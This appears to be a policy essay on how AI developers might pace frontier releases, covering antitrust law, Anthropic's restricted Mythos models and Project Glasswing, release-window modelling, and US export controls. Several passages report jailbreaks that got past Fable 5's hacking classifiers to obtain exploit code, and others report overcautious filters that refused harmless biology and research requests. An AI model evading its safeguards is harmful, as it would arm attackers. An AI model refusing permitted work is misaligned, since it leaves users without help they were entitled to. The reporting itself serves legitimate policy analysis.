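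Developers already track perplexity during training, so they could in principle see a limit approaching, whereas most tests of dangerous abilities need a model that can already attempt the task. But perplexity depends on the text used to measure it, so companies would need a common sample and someone to make sure that nobody had tampered with it.

Kaplan replied on 4 December in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought the limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which they reward a model for completing tasks. If two developers stopped pretraining at the same loss and one then spent months rewarding its model for finding security flaws, that model could become far more dangerous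 without any improvement in the loss measured after pretraining.

Kaplan's objection is strong against using perplexity as the only limit, but OpenAI had proposed using it with other evaluations, so the two companies may agree more than their exchange suggests. It is harder to decide what a developer must prove before it may continue. OpenAI said the first limit should depend on whether people can monitor the models. Pachocki had suggested a successor to the systems that read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour, but Reuters found that he had not specified the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

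### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

Even if the companies settled all of this, American law might still forbid the agreement. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harm to competition, but they treat a few kinds as illegal per se, which means they don't consider the justification. An agreement to limit output is a classic example, because companies that sell less can charge more.

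In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026), a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, writes that a joint pause looks a lot like an illegal agreement between competitors. Each developer may pause by itself, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements. But the features that would make a joint pause work, such as firm commitments, inspections and penalties for breaking it, would also help to prove that an illegal agreement existed. Felstead considers separate contracts between each developer and a common auditor easier to defend, though even then one company's failed safety test could stop another company's product.

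Arguing in court that the pause protects the public might not help. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by saying that price competition would endanger public safety. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a pause that prevents a catastrophe, since most of the people at risk are not the companies' customers. A company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

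*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes fears inside AI companies that working together on safety would attract antitrust investigations, and quotes a request by Anthropic for guidance from regulators. In June 2026, Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

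On 12 September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for developers in democratic countries to coordinate on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Amodei said some forms of coordination would need government support, and asked for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Six days later, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, the plaintiffs claim that the essay and rival executives' public support for it the same day amounted to an agreement that made their subscriptions less valuable. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

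Public support for an essay seems weak evidence of a cartel, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei published the essay. But the lawsuit shows why a company's lawyers might object even to open discussion of a slowdown.

Antitrust officials have been more relaxed about safety talks and more suspicious of antitrust exemptions. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption, since the combination could protect them from new competitors. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for an exemption and said his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, also objected to letting a few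 commercially aligned companies write the rules under an exemption.

Both Lehane and Amodei may be right, because they were talking about different things. Under a 2014 policy statement, the US antitrust agencies generally accept that companies may share technical information about cyberattacks. By the same reasoning, two developers could probably warn each other about a prompt that defeats their safeguards. A promise that neither will launch a new model before March is legally much riskier. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* draws roughly the same line between sharing information about threats and coordinating the pace of development or the timing of releases.

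The Justice Department has considered new guidance and has offered to meet with developers who have specific concerns. Guidance would clarify what the agencies intend to prosecute, but customers and state attorneys general could still sue. Existing statutory exemptions offer only partial protection, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight. A statute that required every frontier developer to stop at a specified capability would largely remove the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying the law instead of making a deal with one another. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution, though he wrote in June that Congress was unlikely to adopt it soon.

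## What happens when the strongest model is held back?

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to sell to the public. The model was unusually good at breaking into software, so Anthropic offered it only to organisations that could use it to find and fix weaknesses in important programs. A badly configured publishing system had already leaked details of the model in late March, according to mtslive in *The Day After Mythos*.

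### What Claude Mythos Preview could do

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker can use to crash it, steal data or take control of the machine. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Attackers need both. The most valuable vulnerabilities are zero-days, which the program's developers don't know about.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious zero-days in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old and was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, the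 model combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's access to complete control of the machine.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the model independently and describes two kinds of test in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In the first, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The second was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps from reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

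AISI's simulated networks had no staff defending them, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, poorly defended networks after someone had given it access. A month later, AISI tested a newer version, which took over the same network in six of ten attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that this version also completed a second simulation that no earlier model had completed.

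### Project Glasswing

Security researchers who find a vulnerability usually tell the software's maker privately and wait about 90 days before publishing it, so the maker can fix it first. Anthropic applied the same idea to a whole model in Project Glasswing. It gave Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners, including Amazon's cloud division, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised them up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

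The most famous result came from Mozilla, which fixed 271 Firefox bugs found by an early version of the model. A similar search with Opus 4.6 had led to only 22 fixes. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) called 271 "an extraordinary number" in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*. Mozilla said an elite human researcher could have found any of the bugs, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. But elite researchers are scarce, and no team of them could have found so many in that time.

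Other software was much harder to fix. The May update on Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in their own systems. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, where the model rated 6,202 flaws high or critical in severity. People had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 91% were real, though only 62% were as serious as the model had rated them. Anthropic had told maintainers about roughly 530 serious flaws, and they had fixed 75. Some maintainers, who are often volunteers, asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

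In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) found the small number of fixes suspicious and objected that Anthropic wanted the public to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic had already said in its own update that most of the 90-day waiting periods were still running and that it had probably missed some fixes. That's plausible, and publishing the details of unfixed flaws would have helped attackers. But a head start does little for defenders if they spend it reading bug reports, and by May there were clearly too few people to write, check and install the fixes.

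### Fable 5, the public version

On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone. It gave Glasswing partners the same underlying model, under the name Claude Mythos 5, without the restrictions on hacking. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes Fable 5 as the first model of this class that ordinary customers could use.

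The difference lies in classifiers, separate AI systems that check what users ask for. If a request to Fable 5 appears to involve hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. In its tests, Fable 5 made no progress on hacking tasks when nobody tried to evade the classifiers. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past the safeguards on almost any request, and found none. But AISI made progress towards one in a short test, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks. It therefore began to keep all traffic on these models for 30 days, to catch attacks that it had missed at first.

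Under another restriction, a weaker model took over without notice when a customer used Fable 5 to build advanced AI. AI researchers protested, and Anthropic promised within days to make the switch visible, as Fortune (2026) reports.

It's hard to tell how ready the safeguards were. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that neither Anthropic nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later, Anthropic declared its safeguards strong enough and released the model. The most charitable explanation is that Anthropic still hoped for precise safeguards in early June and then settled for crude ones. The launch announcement supports this, since Anthropic admitted that it had blocked most questions about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones, to release the model sooner. But the sudden change also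 suggests that a company's judgement of whether its safeguards are strong enough depends partly on how much it wants to launch.

Soon afterwards, a US export-control order forced Anthropic to suspend both models temporarily. By November, their successors followed the same release pattern. Fable 5.2 was on general sale, while Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a version of the same model for vetted security teams and life scientists.

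### Was safety the real reason?

Critics have suggested that Anthropic held Mythos Preview back for publicity, because it was short of chips, or to give its best customers something exclusive. A company can do the right thing for several reasons at once, but each of these reasons would lead it to behave differently.

Anthropic got a lot of publicity. Schneier called Project Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* is also somewhat sympathetic to the cynics, noting that Anthropic was selling a version of the model two months after calling it too dangerous for the public.

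*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reached a more mixed conclusion from the public evidence. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can write exploits. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. People who thought the two models were equal had often looked at an earlier version of Mythos Preview, or at tests on which both scored close to the maximum.

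Epoch AI was much less sure that the model was a big advance in finding flaws. Glasswing partners reported far more vulnerabilities than usual in April and May, but they had up to $100 million of free computing for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. The maintainers of curl, one of the most carefully checked programs in the world, had already used several AI tools on it. Mythos Preview then found one minor vulnerability in curl and raised four false alarms.

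So Schneier has a point about the advertising, but this doesn't undermine the decision to restrict access, because the model improved most at writing exploits, which attackers need. A defender who has found a flaw can usually fix it without an exploit, although a working one helps prove that the flaw is real. Willison, who had no access to the model, also thought the risk was credible and the delay a reasonable trade-off.

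The shortage of chips probably mattered too. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens after the free credits ran out. Fable 5 cost less than half as much, but Anthropic still planned to drop it from ordinary subscriptions after two weeks because it might not have the capacity. Anthropic would have struggled to serve Mythos Preview to everyone in April.

A shortage of computing power explains a high price or a waiting list, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic chose customers by how much damage an attack on their software could do. It also can't explain why Anthropic later limited Mythos 5.2 to vetted customers. Mythos 5.2 starts at $8 and $40, far less than Mythos Preview, and it is the same model as Fable 5.2, which anyone can buy, so the two presumably take about as much computing power to run.

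A company trying to profit from exclusive access would be unlikely to give away free credits. But Anthropic did strengthen its ties with large companies, including the three cloud providers that sell its models, and it could keep using Mythos Preview for its own research. I think safety best explains why Anthropic restricted the model's hacking abilities, while the shortage of chips may help explain why the public had to wait for its other abilities.

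### How long should defenders have a model to themselves?

The cybersecurity researchers Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues tried to calculate this in July 2026. Their model has three players: a developer, a defender and an attacker. The developer moves first by choosing a window, the number of weeks that only the defender has the new AI model. A window of zero means immediate public release. The developer can also keep the AI model from both sides, which the researchers call an embargo.

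Then the defender and the attacker race over one or more vulnerabilities. Each can attempt one step a week. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. Users then install the patch gradually, and everyone has it after about nine weeks. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit. If a patch is already out, the attacker can also work out the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the program.

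A better model makes each step more likely to succeed. Landolt and colleagues estimate, for example, that an attacker with Opus 4.6 has a 14% chance per week of turning a known flaw into an exploit, and one with Mythos Preview a 26% chance. If a step succeeds with probability p each week, it takes 1/p weeks on average. For a single flaw, and without the shortcut through the patch, their estimates imply these times:

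| Who has which model | Attacker's exploit is ready after | Defender ships a patch after |
|---|---|---|
| Both have Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Only the defender has Mythos Preview | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

If both sides get the better model, both speed up, but the attacker's lead grows from about a week and a half to three weeks. Users don't install patches any faster, since that doesn't depend on the model. If only the defender gets the better model, the patch comes out first. Landolt and colleagues therefore conclude that the gap between the two sides' models matters more than how good the models are. An embargo doesn't help, because it leaves both sides with the same old model.

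Losses are measured in units of one week's attacks on unpatched software. When the attacker and defender always have the same model, the defender's losses fall only from 13.8 with GPT-4o to 13.2 with Mythos Preview, while attacks become about a quarter more frequent. When the defender has Mythos Preview and the attacker still has Opus 4.6, the defender's losses fall to 9.5.

The developer subtracts the cost of waiting from the benefit to defenders and chooses the best window. Because the estimates of the models' abilities are uncertain, the researchers repeated the calculation 150 times for each new model with slightly different numbers:

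| New model | Previous model | How often a head start was best | Median head start | Reduction in attacks compared with public release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | GPT-4o | 87% | 25 weeks | 41% |
| Opus 4.5 | o4-mini | 85% | 19 weeks | 32% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 80% | 11 weeks | 14% |
| Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | 95% | 12 weeks | 23% |

These results are for a single vulnerability. With two, the best head start for Mythos Preview is 24 weeks, because the defender has more to fix.

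Anthropic's public launch came after nine weeks, though some partners had used Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement. That wasn't necessarily too early, because Fable 5 has classifiers against hacking. If they work, attackers still can't use the new model's most dangerous abilities. Landolt and colleagues leave such safeguards for future work, but in practice they may matter more than the length of the window, since they let a developer sell the model for most purposes without ending the defenders' head start.

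One weakness of the calculation is that its weekly probabilities are estimates, which five copies of GPT-5.1, each playing a different kind of security expert, made from benchmarks. The advantage for attackers is also less general than the researchers suggest, because on the same estimates it appears only with the three newest models. If both sides used GPT-4o, the defender would ship a patch after about 35 weeks, and the attacker would have an exploit after 39.

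The researchers also assumed the cost of waiting rather than measuring it. They set it at 0.05 units a week, in a range where the best window falls between zero and the maximum, so the exact numbers of weeks deserve little trust. The developer in their model also cares about harm to others as much as about its own costs, which a developer in a race does not. A real company would therefore tend to choose a shorter window.

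The defender in the model can see exactly how far the attacker has got, which no real defender can. Landolt and colleagues argue that this doesn't change the choice of release because the protection comes from the difference in ability. I'm more worried about the assumption that an attacker has to wait for this particular developer. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. If a rival releases one without safeguards ten weeks into a 24-week window, the remaining 14 weeks provide no protection.

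The model also covers only one kind of harm. Giving defenders early access works in cybersecurity because they can use the AI system to remove the weakness. If an AI system can help design a biological virus, early access might help scientists develop a vaccine, but they can't remove people's vulnerability to the virus in ten weeks. This weakens the case for a head start and strengthens the case for permanent restrictions.

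### Models that stay inside the company

The public at least learned from Glasswing that the model existed. A developer can also use a model internally without disclosing it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, argued against this in a 2025 essay, *Training AGI in Secret Would Be Unsafe and Unethical*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do almost any intellectual work people can.

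Kokotajlo expects that the first company to build AGI will, by default, keep it secret for months while using it to speed up its own research. A small group of employees would then have to judge whether the system was safe, without help from the many outside experts who might notice a mistake. The same few people would control a technology that could give them enormous power over everyone else, and neither the public nor most of the government would know enough to object.

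Recent experience gives some support to the first part of this argument. Outside testers found some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities only after two months, and the attack on Hugging Face began in one of OpenAI's own security tests. A company can therefore cause harm with a model that no customer is using. The argument about power depends more on how far ahead the company gets, since a lead that rivals will close in six weeks gives it little power.

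The restrictions on Fable 5 look most one-sided when compared with Anthropic's internal use. Customers could not use the model's full abilities to build better AI, but Anthropic's own researchers could. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, proposed the reverse, with the company that has the best model promising not to use it for frontier AI research while everyone else could. This would slow the leader down and help rivals catch up, so no company is likely to volunteer. The 14-day wait that Anthropic introduced in November is a much smaller step in that direction.

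#### How far behind the public is

Developers rarely announce the day on which their employees start using a model, so the best evidence comes from a few individual cases:

| Model | Evidence of use before release | Minimum lead over the public |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Testers had access for six months | About six months |
| Mythos Preview | Partners had used it for several weeks by 7 April; Fable 5 came out on 9 June | About three months |
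| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI restricted internal work with it on 7 August and released it on 3 September | Almost four weeks |

The second row compares two models of similar ability because the public never got Mythos Preview. All three figures are minimums, since employees probably started using each model before there was any outside sign of it. Three cases are too few to show whether the lead is growing, and the most recent lead is the shortest.

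*Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from summer 2026, guesses that public models will usually be three to six months behind the best internal ones. The author worries that the same delay will matter more as progress accelerates, and illustrates this with the AI Futures Project's forecasts. In the forecast for June 2028, the best internal AI makes software research 2.8 times as fast, and AI that is three months older makes it roughly twice as fast. By February 2029, the best internal AI makes it 84 times as fast, and the older AI 9 times. With the same three-month delay, outsiders would therefore fall from 70% of the insiders' speed to about a tenth of it.

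Those figures come from a forecast of very rapid progress, and the author thinks they exaggerate the gap because outside researchers do a lot of work besides programming. The post also put the chance that developers would stop releasing new generations widely at perhaps 10%. This hasn't happened so far, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since. One reader pointed out that stopping would be difficult because the companies need new models to keep their revenue growing.

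#### Access for outside researchers

The post recommends that developers give outside safety researchers the same models as their own staff. The author thinks those researchers could soon spend billions of dollars on AI work to make AI safer, but would get much less for the money with an older model. A reader added a good argument for employees who care about safety: only one company will lead at the critical time, and most of them probably won't work there.

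People who use a model as an assistant mainly need the strongest version at a reasonable price, but those who study the model itself may also need a version without safeguards. The author expected safeguards to be a minor problem, but several readers disagreed. One said restrictions on hacking had become a huge obstacle to research on AI control, which looks for ways to use AI safely even if it can't be trusted. Another said Fable 5 often refused to help with ordinary strategy research.

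Independent evaluators don't have consistent access either. According to the discussion, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, could not use Fable 5 without its limits on AI research. METR got a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards to test before release. A METR researcher said that always having to work with Fable 5's safeguards would make it much harder to measure how well the model does AI research, one of the abilities regulators would most like to know about.

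#### Does secrecy protect anyone?

The main argument for keeping a model inside the company is that outsiders can't misuse it without access. They can't ask it for attack code, and rivals can't copy it through distillation. For a model with no working safeguards, this is a strong argument against general release.

The case for withholding the strongest model from researchers is weaker. Giving fifty known researchers access on a monitored server is much less risky than giving it to millions of anonymous customers. If a company already trusts thousands of employees with the model, admitting a few more people on similar terms wouldn't add much risk. Developers will also want controls to protect against dishonest employees, and those controls would make outside access safer.

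Secrecy does little to prevent theft of the weights, which are on the company's servers whether or not anyone can buy access. Spies may be less interested in a model they haven't heard of, but the Mythos leak suggests that companies aren't very good at keeping such models secret. A company could announce what a model can do, and let outsiders test it, without giving anybody the weights. This would answer much of Kokotajlo's objection while keeping most of the protection. Rivals would still learn how far ahead the company was, which I suspect is a large part of why companies hesitate.

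### Who gains and who loses under selective access

Large organisations with good security teams benefit most clearly. In June, Anthropic added about 150 partners, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It chose organisations whose software many others rely on, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people.

This is a sensible way to protect the most people with the fewest copies of the model. A small firm that runs Firefox and Linux only has to install the fixes. But nobody uses Mythos to check the booking system that was written for the firm in 2014. The firm can also be worse off for a while after a fix comes out, because attackers can study the patch and attack whoever hasn't installed it. In simulations by Landolt and colleagues with two vulnerabilities and slow installation, attackers relied on this method up to 54% of the time.

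Small firms could buy Claude Security, a tool that uses Anthropic's public models to find and fix vulnerabilities. Businesses fixed more than 2,100 with it in three weeks. In October, Anthropic also let security professionals apply for three levels of access, so a team no longer had to be a Glasswing partner. Glasswing's 200 members were a small fraction of the hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals that Anthropic had said in June would probably need the most advanced tools.

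Foreign organisations had to wait longer. All eleven launch partners were American, and access expanded in June to organisations in more than 15 countries, reportedly including NATO and South Korea's Samsung, according to 9to5Mac (2026). After the export-control order, Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 first for a group of US organisations. A hospital in Brazil may run the same software as one in Ohio, but a foreign company, and now a foreign government, decides when its security staff can use the model to check it.

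It is harder to judge whether the public gained overall. People got safer browsers and operating systems without paying for them. They also waited two months for a model that was better at programming, science and office work, most of which has nothing to do with hacking. Biologists lost more, because even after the launch Fable 5 passed most of their questions to an older model until they got into a separate programme.

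Independent testers had the least influence. AISI could check Anthropic's claims because Anthropic let it, whereas Epoch AI had to piece together its answer from benchmarks and partners' reports. Partners who get a valuable model for free also have a reason to soften their criticism. A developer that wants outsiders to believe its model is too dangerous to sell could give access to a few sceptics as well as its customers, and let the sceptics publish whatever they find.

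## How did the US government gain a say over release?

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Donald Trump cancelled a Biden-era requirement for AI companies to share their safety tests with the government. Seventeen months later, his administration forced Anthropic to take its two newest models offline and got OpenAI to launch its next model only for customers whose names officials had seen. Congress had given the administration no new power over AI releases in the meantime.

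### Testing by agreement

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models for national security risks. On 5 May 2026, it announced agreements to examine models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before their release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements built on partnerships CAISI announced earlier. Anthropic had already been cooperating with government testers for almost two years.

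Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weakened safeguards or none, so that testers can see what the models can do rather than how often they refuse. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some of the work can happen on classified systems. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

The agreements gave the government information but no veto. If CAISI found that a model could write dangerous attack code, it could tell the developer and hope the developer would fix the problem or delay the release.

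### An order that disclaims licensing

Claude Mythos Preview, the hacking-capable model Anthropic announced in April, added to the pressure for stronger measures. An early draft of an executive order would have made government vetting mandatory, and a draft that Trump abandoned in May provided for 90 days of government access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. On 2 June, he signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which provides for up to 30 days of access and makes participation voluntary.

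Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, uses classified tests of models' hacking abilities to decide which are "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government early access to a covered model and work with officials to choose "trusted partners", organisations that get the model before others so that they can protect important computer systems.

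The order places the 30 days before the trusted partners get the model, though news reports often describe them as the time before public release. If a developer used all 30 days and then gave its partners a nine-week head start, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, the public would get the model about 13 weeks after the government did.

To address fears of licensing, section 3(c) provides that nothing in section 3, which creates the voluntary review, authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. The clause doesn't forbid licensing, and section 5 leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact. The Commerce Department could therefore still demand a licence under export-control law, and it did so ten days later.

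### Anthropic's models go offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected security partners on Tuesday, 9 June. The government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, and it had about 90 minutes to comply.

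The letter covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. A developer can block a country fairly easily, but a user's location doesn't reveal their citizenship. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on users' citizenship, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. If Anthropic becomes able to sort its users by citizenship, a similar order could block everyone except Americans from using the model.

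Lutnick's letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, published that evening, said that officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the directive to a report by researchers at Amazon. They had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

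Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models. Many weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one exploit. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had unlocked routine defensive work, which its filters blocked only because it had made them overcautious.

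The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the government's public explanation was thin. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the decision rested on an official risk evaluation and that such assessments were CAISI's job. He wouldn't confirm or deny a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see why the original ones made an emergency shutdown necessary.

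Officials may have had evidence they couldn't disclose. They may also have reasoned that a false alarm would cost Anthropic a few weeks of sales, while ignoring a real threat could give foreign spies the best hacking tool in the world. That would justify acting quickly, but it doesn't explain why the shutdown had to last more than two weeks if weaker models could do the same things.

Lutnick eased the controls in stages. On 26 June, he allowed a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. This version had fewer safeguards but came back first because officials could approve its users by name, which they couldn't do for Fable 5's public users. On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) counts 18 days offline,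 while Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* counts 19, which fits the day customers regained access to Fable 5.

By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that stopped Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company promised to expand the government's early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards around them. It also offered to provide staff and computing power for government tests and to warn the government quickly about serious jailbreaks. These promises may matter more than the filter because they apply to every such model Anthropic makes.

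Anthropic also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to rate jailbreaks. Under the draft, a jailbreak's rating depends on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score close to zero on added ability. A shared scale might have prevented the June shutdown if officials had accepted the test results behind the ratings.

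### Was access to a model an export?

Exporting usually means sending something abroad, but US law also recognises "deemed exports". If a company in California gives controlled technology to a Brazilian engineer in the next office, the law treats this as an export to Brazil. Lutnick's directive applied this idea to using an AI model over the internet.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. A provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. A regulation also lets BIS tell a particular company that it needs a licence because its product might end up with military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. BIS calls this an "is informed" letter. It had sent one to Nvidia about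 exports to China, but had never before used one to restrict foreign access to a frontier model.

The directive was broader than the regulation, which concerns the military intelligence services of certain countries. The directive applied to every foreign national, including a Canadian lawyer who wanted help with a contract.

The argument about access is more fundamental. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology. People who use Fable 5 send questions and receive answers, but never see the weights or source code. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS itself advised companies that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought BIS lacked that power.

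The Commerce Department's best reply would probably be that access may amount to a slow release of the technology if a foreign company can copy much of a model's ability by collecting its answers, a practice called distillation. But the export rules exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

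The law professor Alan Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to the government. He wrote in Lawfare, before the letter became public, that there was at least a plausible legal framework. He has also suggested that an individual answer might count as technology if it contained information needed to develop a controlled item. This seems a better argument than treating every conversation as an export. But Lutnick's letter placed the licence requirement on the models themselves and didn't specify any dangerous answers.

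In a letter on 18 June, members of Congress asked Lutnick about what they called a significant new use of export controls (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. The controls were gone a week later. Anthropic negotiated over the directive instead of going to court, and HSF Kramer thinks negotiating may be faster for other companies too. A developer that loses sales every day can't wait for a judge to decide what "release" means, so even a legally doubtful order can be effective.

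Kessler told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the letter and had not needed to. The State, Defense and Energy departments do examine applications for ordinary export licences, so Commerce could remove a product from the market with fewer departments involved than it needs to license an export.

### OpenAI delays GPT-5.6

OpenAI unveiled GPT-5.6 on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. Altman said the company had planned to release it to everyone that day. But at the government's request, OpenAI started with a small group of partners. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, which draws on reporting by The Information, attributes the request to concerns at the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology. Altman reportedly told staff that the administration would approve customers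 case by case.

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) is milder, saying only that the company had shared its partners' participation with the government. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that OpenAI described a process in which it sent names and officials gave feedback. According to Techopedia, Lutnick had reportedly phoned Altman to warn him against a public release without prior approval. That account is second-hand, but if it is right, "request" understates the pressure on OpenAI.

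OpenAI's own safety rules didn't require the delay. The strongest version of the model, GPT-5.6 Sol, found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working exploit by itself. OpenAI therefore placed it below the "Critical" threshold. But the company said its tests couldn't cover every way people might combine the model with other tools, and gave this as a reason for a phased release. It also planned two more weeks of human testing before the general launch, so the government may have caused only part of the delay.

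CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Late on 7 July, OpenAI announced that anyone could use GPT-5.6 from 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". A White House official objected to the phrase, saying that no permission was "required or granted" because the companies alone decided the timing and scope of releases.

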